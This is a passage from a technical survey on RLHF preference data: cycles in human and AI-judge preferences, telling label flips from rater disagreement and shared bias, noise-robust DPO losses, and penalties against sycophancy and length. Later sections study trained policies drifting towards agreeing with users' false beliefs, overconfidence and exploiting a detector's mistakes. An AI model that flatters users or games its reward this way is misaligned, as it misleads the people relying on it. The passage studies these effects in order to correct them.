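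Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson (2005) compared several models of Tversky's data and supported his conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that they did not include a mix of consistent rankings among those models. There is less support for the lexicographic semiorder as the mechanism, since Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit one. Some people may have real cycles, but these seem to be uncommon even with gambles designed to produce them.

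### Five cycles in 8,099

Cycles can also arise when different people's preferences are combined, and the best evidence on how often this happens comes from elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They converted each person's ratings into a ranking, then checked which option in each pair the majority ranked higher.

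Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle among the leading candidates, and it disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. They also checked every set of three options, including those that couldn't affect the winner, and found cycles in five of 8,099 (0.06%). If voters ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would range from 5.6% with three voters to 8.8% with very many. The average survey had about 1,700 respondents, so random rankings would have produced roughly 700 cycles.

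Barbaro and Kurella attribute the difference to the structure of political opinion. Voters give lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale, so relatively few rank a centrist party last. In the 2017 Dutch election, two of the majorities among three leading parties were very narrow, one of them 376 to 368. But a cycle would have required many more people with one particular ranking, which only about 5% of respondents held, so resampling the survey hardly ever produced a cycle.

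Majority preferences can be consistent even when voters don't agree on a single scale. In about half of the elections, the ratings took three dimensions to describe, and majorities still almost never cycled. Raters who weigh accuracy, clarity and tone differently might likewise have consistent majority preferences.

In 93.4% of cases in the surveys, the option with the highest Borda score was also the Condorcet winner, so a fitted reward might only rarely pass over a Condorcet winner.

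The method could not detect cycles within one person's preferences, because a person's ratings always give a consistent order. Elections also involve a few familiar options, while a language model can produce any number of responses. Liu, Long and colleagues' theorem suggests that a small panel's preferences will contain a cycle once there are enough responses.

### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

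Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare responses. Such models are mostly consistent on Tversky's gambles. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama on five sets of gambles, using six wordings of the question. They found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 instances, all from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

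Three studies measured cycles in models' judgments of responses. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare all pairs in sets of four responses. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used sets of three long answers to a question. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used sets of three responses and two older judges.

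None of these rates means much without a baseline. Suppose a judge has a fixed order A, B, C and errs on each pair with probability ε. A cycle requires an error either on A against C alone or on both of the other pairs, so its probability is

ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

The table's last column gives the error rate that would explain each result, computed with this formula for sets of three and the corresponding calculation for sets of four.

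| Judge | Responses per set | Sets with a cycle | Random error rate that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 4.7% | 5% |
| Llama-4 | 3 | 12.2% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 3 | 15.3% | 19% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 4.0–8.5% | 4–9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 20.9–22.9% | 30–35% |

Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three and 62.5% of sets of four, so the rates of 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 12.2% for Llama-4 indicate that DeepSeek-V3.2 is the more consistent judge. Modest random error could account for all the rates except GPT-3.5-Turbo's, which is close to the rate for random choice. Even less error may explain the rates for Jahan and colleagues' judges, because Jahan and colleagues class a triple as untestable if one answer has already won both its comparisons, and leaving out such triples raises the cycle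 rate.

*Voting with the Graph* assumes that cycles are random error. Its method finds a ranking that contradicts few of the judge's choices, discards those choices and computes rewards from the rest. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, a model trained this way scored 52.9%, compared with 51.6% for one trained on plain win rates. Scores varied by about one point between training runs, so the difference is only weak evidence that the discarded choices were noise.

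The same paper has better evidence for a different claim, that most of a judge's errors are not random. With one prompt, Qwen3-32B agreed with the reference labels 85.7% of the time, and 6.7% of its sets contained a cycle. If the other 14.3% were independent random errors, and the judge erred as often on the remaining pairs, about a third of the sets would have contained a cycle. The judge must have made many of its errors consistently, as it would if it had a stable order that differed from the reference. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate. It can also result from ties, which can't be part of a cycle in this measure. Another prompt cut the rate to 2.3%, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to how readily the judge declares a tie.

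### Position bias

Some cycles arise because a judge favours whichever response it sees first or second. If a judge always picks the first response and the order is random, each response in a pair is equally likely to win, and 25% of triples will be cyclic. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to this. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three choices depended on the order of the responses.

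GPT-4-Turbo was less sensitive to order. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results gave 17–44% fewer cycles than using one order at random. Part of that reduction may have come from the averaging, which also reduces other random errors. Some cycles remained even on instructions where the order made no difference to any of the three choices. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles, so position bias can't be the only cause of cycles.

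GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three models that wrote the responses were about equally good. Random error would produce this pattern because it most easily reverses close judgments, but a judge that weighs several qualities against one another would also produce it. When Xu and colleagues averaged the judge's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared.

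### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain a model's choices. They had seven models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models judged each pair repeatedly, with the items in both orders and with four wordings.

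If preferences follow one underlying order with the same kind of noise on every item, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. Random flips don't change this. In nearly all cases, Chawla and colleagues found that A beat C less often than this, by more than sampling error would explain. The shortfalls remained significant when they held the wording and order fixed. A shortfall can occur without a cycle, for example if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time but A beats C only 80% of the time.

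They then fitted a model with up to five orderings, in which each choice follows one ordering picked at random. In most cases, this model predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of orderings for the dilemmas ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

These orderings need not represent values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is 19th among US cities. City populations have a true order, so these rankings are errors, but they are too structured to be independent noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

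More labels from such a judge would average out random error but would only measure the mix of orderings more precisely.

### People's choices between responses

None of the studies of AI judges measured how often people's own choices among three responses to the same prompt form a cycle. Common ways of collecting preferences can't reveal these cycles. The raters for InstructGPT ranked several responses at once, which rules out cycles within each rater's ranking, and the experts whom Lv and colleagues recruited saw only two reports per query, too few to form a cycle.

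Jahan and colleagues' dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but nearly all of them come from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange. One comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has the higher score. Scores are numbers, so preferences derived from them can't cycle, even if the voters' own preferences did.

The closest human data come from Chawla and colleagues, who also fitted their model to people's answers to the car dilemmas. One ordering, which protected children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of choices, and another, which protected doctors and executives, accounted for 26%. Because the data pool many people's answers, the orderings may reflect disagreement between people more than inconsistency within any one person.

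A study of human raters could have each person judge all three pairs, but it would also need a noise baseline. In the small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side again 68% of the time after three days. Raters who had a stable preference on each pair but chose against it 20% of the time would also repeat their choice 68% of the time. By the formula above, they would produce cycles in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of triples even if none of their preferences were cyclic. If 5% of triples were truly cyclic, the rate would rise only to about 18%. Detecting that difference with one label per pair would take about 1,700 triples, even if the researchers knew the error rate exactly.

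## Whether the three errors can be told apart from the labels

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare responses A and B once, and 60% choose A. At least four explanations fit.

- A is slightly better. Its true reward is 0.41 higher, and σ(0.41) is 60%.
- A is better by 0.69 and would win 67% of clean comparisons, but raters flip 20% of labels, and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.67 is 60%.
- Raters are divided. 60% of them always prefer A and 40% always prefer B.
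- B is better by 1, but A is longer, and raters give it 1.41 of extra credit for length. The bias raises A's win rate from 27% to 60%.

A developer should correct the loss if labels were flipped, decide whom to please if the raters are divided, and train the policy to produce B if the labels are biased. But if the labels don't identify the raters, each one is an independent draw with a 60% chance of favouring A in all four cases. Any given set of 1,000 labels is therefore equally probable under each explanation, and no statistic can tell the explanations apart, however many labels are collected.

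Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. If two accounts of the raters imply the same win rate, any test that uses only anonymous labels will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. They also consider raters who have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. If 20% of raters preferred A and the other 80% picked at random, A would win 60% of the time.

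Labels on other pairs give a little evidence about the flip rate. If the rate is the same for every pair, no win rate can exceed one minus the flip rate, so a single pair with 95% agreement limits the flip rate to at most 5%. But if raters err more on some pairs than on others, they could still flip 20% of the labels on A and B.

### What extra measurements can separate

The table gives the results that further measurements would produce under each explanation, assuming that raters don't remember their earlier answers and that B beats a third response, C, in 74% of labels.

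| Explanation | Two raters agree | One rater repeats the choice | A beats C | A beats B at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better by 0.41 | 52% | 52% | 81% | 60% |
| A better by 0.69, 20% flips | 52% | 52% | 77% | 60% |
| Raters divided 60 to 40 | 52% | 100% | 34–100% | Depends on the raters |
| B better by 1, bias towards length | 52% | 52% | 81% | 27% |

**Repeat labels from one rater** identify the division. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let m be a rater's average score over many repeats. Two labels from the same rater have an average product of m², while two labels from different raters have an average product equal to the square of the mean of m. The probability of disagreement is half of one minus the average product, so

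disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = ½ × variance of m across raters

This is 48 percentage points for the divided raters and zero for the other three explanations. Repeats can't separate a close call from a slip, because both make raters contradict themselves. They also don't show why raters differ. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters who understand "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each can answer perfectly consistently, but the remedy for their disagreement is clearer instructions, not a separate reward for each of them.

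Repeats are cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and calculate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random. But for a rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats would still have a standard error of about 9 points. Averages over a dataset are more precise, and repeating 1,000 different pairs once each would measure average self-disagreement to within about 1.6 points. Raters who remember their earlier choices could look more consistent than they are, although most of Wu's participants did not notice when their choices were swapped.

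A "no preference" button would identify the people who choose at random, provided that they use it. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, adding a "don't know" option to surveys changes the answers greatly, because people often give an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Adding raters to the same pair only measures the 60% more precisely. To find groups with different preferences, a developer needs the same people to judge many pairs and a record of who gave each label. The developer can then check whether those who chose A also chose the longer response elsewhere. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an analysis of DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that ordinary pairwise labels can be insufficient when unrecorded groups have different preferences, and that developers then need richer feedback, such as a third answer option.

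If every pair has a right answer and raters err independently, three raters per pair can reveal whether errors lean towards longer responses, which two raters can't. Suppose that in a large dataset each rater chooses the longer response half the time, and two raters agree on 68% of pairs. The longer response may be better in half the pairs, with raters erring 20% of the time in either direction. Or it may be better in only 30%, with raters choosing it 96% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse. Two raters' labels have the same joint distribution in both cases. With three raters, all three choose the longer response on 26% of pairs in the first case and 28% in the second. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on training classifiers with few labels, reproduces the general proof that identifying the error rates takes three noisy labels per item.

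Even with the third label, a second explanation fits the data equally well, with better and worse swapped. The longer response might be better in 70% of pairs, with raters choosing it 30% of the time when it is better and 96% of the time when it is worse. We can rule this out only by assuming that raters are usually right. If raters make the same mistakes on the same pairs, the method treats their shared answer as correct.

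Swapping the order of the two responses tests for position bias. If raters choose the first response 70% of the time whatever it is, and A comes first in three quarters of comparisons, A wins 60% overall. Separating the two orders shows that A wins 70% of the time when it is first and 30% when it is second. Swapping doesn't detect length bias, because raters who favour length will favour the longer response in either position.

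Labels on all three pairs in a triple can separate flips from a small gap between scores, because flips break the rule that the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C. The effect is hard to detect. A beats C 81% of the time without flips and 77% with them, and it would take nearly 1,000 labels on each pair for that difference to reach two standard errors. A division among raters can produce the same shortfall, but length bias doesn't, because the biased scores still add up. A cycle that occurs more often than chance predicts would rule out any single score.

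**Changing one feature** can reveal the length bias. If someone trims A to the length of B without removing anything useful, and A's win rate falls to 27%, raters were giving A 1.41 of credit for its extra length. Calling that credit a bias takes a further judgement, because a longer explanation may help. The method also finds only the biases that somebody thought to test, and an edit rarely changes only one feature. Shortening an answer often removes an example or a caveat too.

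Expert or verifiable answers can show whether the majority is right, which the labels alone can't. If 60% of labelers prefer solution A to solution B for a mathematics problem, and only A contains an error, the majority is wrong. This works only where someone can check the answer, and experts have shared tastes that can bias their judgments too.

### A bias that every rater shares

When all raters share a bias, comparing them with one another cannot reveal it. If a score s fits the labels perfectly, then any candidate true reward r fits them equally well when combined with a shared bias of s − r.

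Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward. Even someone who could predict a person's every choice couldn't deduce what the person wants. They add that whatever an agent then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward consistent with the evidence.

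Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, where simplicity is the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and follows fixed rules, or that they want exactly what they do and never err. Ordinary reward modelling comes close to assuming the second when it treats every consistent tilt in the labels as part of the reward. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour the same and barely changes the program length. For example, a rater who tries to choose responses they consider good produces the same labels as a rater with the opposite values who tries to choose responses they consider bad.

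Their claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex than these rests on informal arguments. For example, they argue that a full account of human bias needs many details, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a full account of human behaviour needs those details too. If people pursue goals and make characteristic mistakes, describing the goals and the mistakes may be the shortest description of their behaviour. A similar argument would count against physics, since one could put every event into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty.

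This objection doesn't remove the problem of reversed signs. Physicists can often design an experiment for which two theories predict different results, but a reward and its negative, each with its matching planner, predict the same choice in every experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want or how well they pursue it, which observation alone can't supply. For preference data this requirement is fairly mild, since few developers would hesitate to assume that raters usually try to choose the better response. It is harder to decide how much of a consistent taste for length or reassurance to count as error.

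In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two sets of assumptions on simulated people who moved around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Both sets assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. One also assumes that the person is close to optimal, and the other that the observer knows the true reward on some of the tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but this benefit was much smaller than the loss from imitating planning with a neural network instead of using an exact but slightly wrong model.

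Learning a bias may be easier with preference data, since a bias towards length can be described with one or two numbers rather than a whole planner. Suppose that on mathematics problems with checked answers, raters choose the longer of two equally good solutions 80% of the time. This bias adds 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, to the longer solution's learned reward. If A is longer than B by the same amount, subtracting 1.39 from the learned gap of 0.41 leaves −0.98, so B now has the higher reward. The correction assumes that raters overvalue length equally in mathematics and in, say, advice about a divorce, where more detail might be useful. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

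### Evidence that disagreement has structure

Most preference datasets lack repeats, edits and checked answers, so researchers have looked for patterns in the disagreements. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained individual raters' labels for two datasets whose labels had previously been released only in combined form. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Excluding pairs on which raters reported only ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about the better response on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater considered the first response significantly better and at least one considered the second significantly better.

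Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

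Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error, but their table does not support so strong a conclusion. All ten of their categories describe the prompt or the responses, and none covers lapses of attention, so the table could not have shown that such lapses were common. Raters may also disagree about two responses of different lengths for reasons other than length. Repeat labels from the same raters would have resolved much of this uncertainty. Still, the finding about length is useful because it shows that a bias need not be uniform. Raters favour longer responses on average, yet often disagree about how long a response should be, so one dataset can contain both a systematic bias and real differences in preference.

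Ordinary reward models largely fail to distinguish pairs on which raters agree from pairs on which they are sharply divided. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, predicted an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

Automatic tools for finding bad labels have the same difficulty. They flag labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability, and a label that reflects a minority taste can get as low a probability as one from a wrong click. The tool that Pan and colleagues used marked 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as suspect.

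Ghafouri and colleagues come closer to testing stability directly. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 44 of the 136 cases the content was identical, and the researchers classed 25 of those as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion to report. They based this partly on whether the content gave anyone grounds for an opinion, so the classification depends on the content as well as the rater.

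They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. But nobody rated identical wording twice, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from ordinary instability in a person's ratings.

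Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by taking how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as financial harm, and dividing it by the variation among randomly chosen prompts that the person had rated. A careful rater who distinguishes mild from severe cases within a theme could therefore count as inconsistent without ever contradicting themselves.

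The label changes come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels of consistent raters gave a different majority from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine these two counts, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts and 28 is 18.6% of about 150. Drawing panels from a random half of the raters would show how many labels change only because the pool is smaller.

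The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. If inconsistency were just random error around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had similar averages. But we can't tell from the ratings whether the consistent raters were right to be stricter or simply called everything on a theme harmful. Filtering out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half the difference, about 6.6 points, though the paper's summary gives the full 13.2 as the effect of filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

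### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, makes raters favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a share f of labels comes from raters in this state, and they are more likely to choose the validating response by δ, its recorded win rate rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even pair becomes 53 to 47. The validating response then has a learned reward lead of 0.12, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would favour it by 3.3 to 1.

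Strain on raters could produce any of the patterns that developers try to separate, depending on how it is distributed. If it varies independently from one label to the next and pushes raters in no consistent direction, it acts like random error. If it pushes them in the same direction, it is a systematic bias, and if it changes with the task or the time of day, it is hidden context. The timing of repeat labels then matters, because a rater who judges the same pair twice in one bad afternoon may give the same answer both times.

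This is still a hypothesis. The algebra holds under its assumptions, but the values of f and δ are illustrative, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from work comparing responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and propose two tests. The first is an audit in which models answer 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and software measures how quickly and how often the answers validate the user's feelings. The second is a pilot on three versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of training. They have not collected data for either test.

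The pilot would test whether its measures of emotional style work. It couldn't show that the style came from the raters, since a company might have trained for warmth on purpose. The prediction most directly about the labels is that raters prefer validation more as they are exposed to more distressing content. Testing this requires rater identities, timestamps and records of what each rater had recently read, which companies rarely publish.

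## Whether correcting one error makes another worse

Because developers can rarely tell the three errors apart, they often apply a remedy for one error to data that contain all three.

### Losses that allow for flipped labels

Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as right with probability 1 − ε. If m is the learned gap in favour of the recorded choice, the loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)

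Chowdhury and colleagues show that smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips on the loss. It shrinks the learned gaps a second time. For a true gap of 1, a 20% flip rate reduces the learned gap to 0.57, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduces it further to 0.34. Smoothing does help when a pair has only one label. The ordinary loss keeps widening the gap for that pair, while the smoothed loss stops widening it at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so training pushes a large network less strongly toward memorizing a wrong label.

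Their method, robust DPO, removes the shrinkage by using the noise-corrected loss. They prove that with n labels and d policy parameters, the policy's shortfall in true reward is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). The proof assumes a simple log-linear policy and a starting policy that covers the possible responses well. In their tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's preference data, flipped labels harmed robust DPO less than ordinary or smoothed DPO.

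Both methods assume one flip rate for the whole dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate rate for each pair of responses. A small logistic model predicts the rate from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the gap between their learned rewards. Training alternates between the logistic model and the policy.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards a recorded label when the assumed flip rate is 20%. A negative number means the loss pushes the policy away from the label.

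| Loss | Label the model considers 5% likely | Label the model considers 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Smoothed DPO | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.28 | 0.38 |
| Flip-aware DPO | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Robust DPO trains the policy most strongly towards labels that look wrong, and relies on other labels to cancel the effect of those that are wrong. The flip-aware loss gives little weight to labels that look wrong. If its estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, it trains the policy towards the response that the rater rejected.

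Xu and colleagues flipped labels in the UltraFeedback dataset and trained a 1-billion-parameter model. The first three rows give accuracy on clean test pairs, and the last gives the win rate against the starting model, as judged by another language model.

| Measure | DPO | Smoothed | Robust | Flip-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no added flips | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, 20% flips | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
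| Accuracy, 40% flips | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Win rate, 40% flips | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |

The flip-aware loss did as well with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%. Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a formula based on features of the pair exceeded a threshold, so the method could learn the rule and reverse it. The same result would be surprising with random, independent errors, which follow no such rule, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles them.

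The method also can't distinguish a labelling mistake from an unusual opinion. Suppose most raters favour long answers, but a few careful ones reject an answer because it is padded. A model that has learned the majority's preference will assign a low probability to the careful raters' labels. The method will then discount those labels, so correcting for random error will strengthen the systematic bias towards long answers.

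### Undoing flips restores the bias

A perfect correction for flips still leaves the bias in place, so it recovers r* + b, the true reward plus the bias. In the earlier example with a bias of 1.5 towards the worse response, the learned gap without flips is −0.50. A 20% flip rate shrinks the gap to −0.30, and the correction restores it to −0.50. At β = 0.1, the correction raises the policy's share for the worse response from 95% to 99.3%.

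The flips had protected the policy only by weakening everything it learned, including real differences in quality. A developer who corrects for flips and wants to keep the same optimization pressure should therefore raise β. The correction can also help counter a bias that the reward model brings from pretraining, because it restores the influence of the labels that would override that bias.

Correcting for label flips that never happened can make disagreement among raters look like irrationality. In the example of three equal groups with different rankings, the win rates around the cycle are 67% each and add up to 2, the most that any mix of consistent rankings can produce. If a developer wrongly assumes a 20% flip rate, the corrected rates are 78% each and add up to 2.33. Because this total is above 2, some raters would seem to have cyclic preferences, although none do.

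### Majority voting

Another way to remove slips is to have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This works well when the raters share an opinion and err independently. But if their opinions differ, it discards the size of the majority and makes the majority's choice look nearly certain.

In the earlier example about college admissions, 80% of users prefer the answer that doesn't mention the Pell Grant. Training on individual labels gives that answer a learned reward 1.39 higher than the other answer's. If 11 users vote on each pair and the majority decides the label, the preferred answer wins 98.8% of the time, and its lead grows to 4.4. If the policy was equally likely to give either answer at the start, then at β = 1 the chance that it mentions the grant falls from 20% with individual labels to about 1% with majority votes.

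Majority voting also amplifies a shared bias. With the bias of 1.5, 38% of individual labels favour the better response, but only 20% of 11-label majority votes do, so the learned gap widens from −0.50 to −1.39. A developer can avoid much of this by collecting several labels per pair and training on all of them rather than on the majority vote. The extra labels still reduce chance variation, and the learned gap reflects how many raters disagreed.

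### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

If a developer knows which feature raters overvalue, the obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward of responses that have it. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract for agreement with a user's false belief. As before, let q be the starting rate of agreement, and let M₁ and M₀ be the average weights exp(r̂/β) of agreeing and correcting responses. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies its weight by exp(−λ/β), so

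new odds of agreement = q/(1 − q) × (M₁/M₀) × exp(−λ/β)

Agreement stays at its starting rate when the last two factors cancel, which requires

λ = β · ln(M₁/M₀)

No penalty is needed if M₁ is no larger than M₀. If every agreeing response scores exactly 1 higher than every correction, the penalty is 1 at any β.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, this penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. The divergence has two parts. One measures the change in the share of agreeing responses, and the other measures changes in relative probabilities within the agreeing group and within the correcting group. The penalty leaves the second part at zero, so it doesn't change how much more likely a clear correction is than a muddled one.

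The right penalty usually depends on β. In the earlier example, where one agreeing response in ten was awful and the rest were slightly more popular than any correction, the formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 0.1. Using 0.30 at β = 0.1 would let agreement rise from 30% to 52%.

The right penalty on agreement also depends on other corrections to the reward. Suppose agreement would have a reward lead of 1 with no flipped labels, but flipping 20% of them shrinks the learned lead to 0.57. A penalty of 0.57 then stops the amplification. If the developer later corrects the loss for flips, the lead returns to 1 and exceeds the penalty by 0.43, which would raise agreement from 30% to 97% at β = 0.1. Developers should therefore correct for flips before they set the penalty.

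Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement constant. Agreement can still rise on particular prompts without changing the average. Suppose agreement starts at 30% on every prompt, and the reward is 1 higher for agreement on half the prompts and 1 higher for correction on the other half. At β = 1, a penalty of about 0.21 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

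Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. The penalty needs a detector that recognizes both stated and implied agreement, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so when raters disagree over values, someone has to decide whether there is a false belief to correct.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

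Penalizing one feature can change others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model, subtracting up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
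| Confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. TriviaQA asks open-ended factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Accuracy on MMLU didn't change, and any change in sycophancy wasn't statistically significant. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline.

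Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, the reward model favours both length and confidence, and once the penalty makes length unprofitable, optimization shifts to confidence. But the penalty could have the same effect without any reward for confidence. By the covariance rule for weak pressure, a penalty of λ per unit of length changes the average of any other feature C by about

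−λ · Cov₀(C, length) / β

Caveats take up space, so confident answers tend to be shorter, and the covariance between confidence and length is negative. Penalizing length then raises confidence even if the reward model doesn't favor confident answers. The experiment doesn't show whether confidence rose because of this covariance or because the reward model favors confidence. Making the reward model neutral about confidence would help only in the second case.

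Length is also linked to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, and an agreement penalty could make answers longer. However, the length penalty in their training experiment did not measurably increase sycophancy.

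### Why a fixed test set cannot certify the repair

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by counting how many pairs it ranks correctly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers the true reward. They construct four starting policies with the same reward models, true reward and test set. The test scores are therefore the same in all four cases, but training has a different outcome in each.

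Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting policy, each with a variance of 1, and the learned reward is linear. The true reward falls by 0.3 for each unit of extra length and by 1 for each unit of extra confidence. At β = 1, a length penalty of 1 shortens answers by one unit. If length and confidence are uncorrelated, the true reward rises by 0.3. If their covariance is −0.5, confidence also rises by half a unit, and the true reward falls by 0.2. A fixed test set gives the same score in both cases, even if the true reward of every response in it is known, because the score does not depend on the starting policy.

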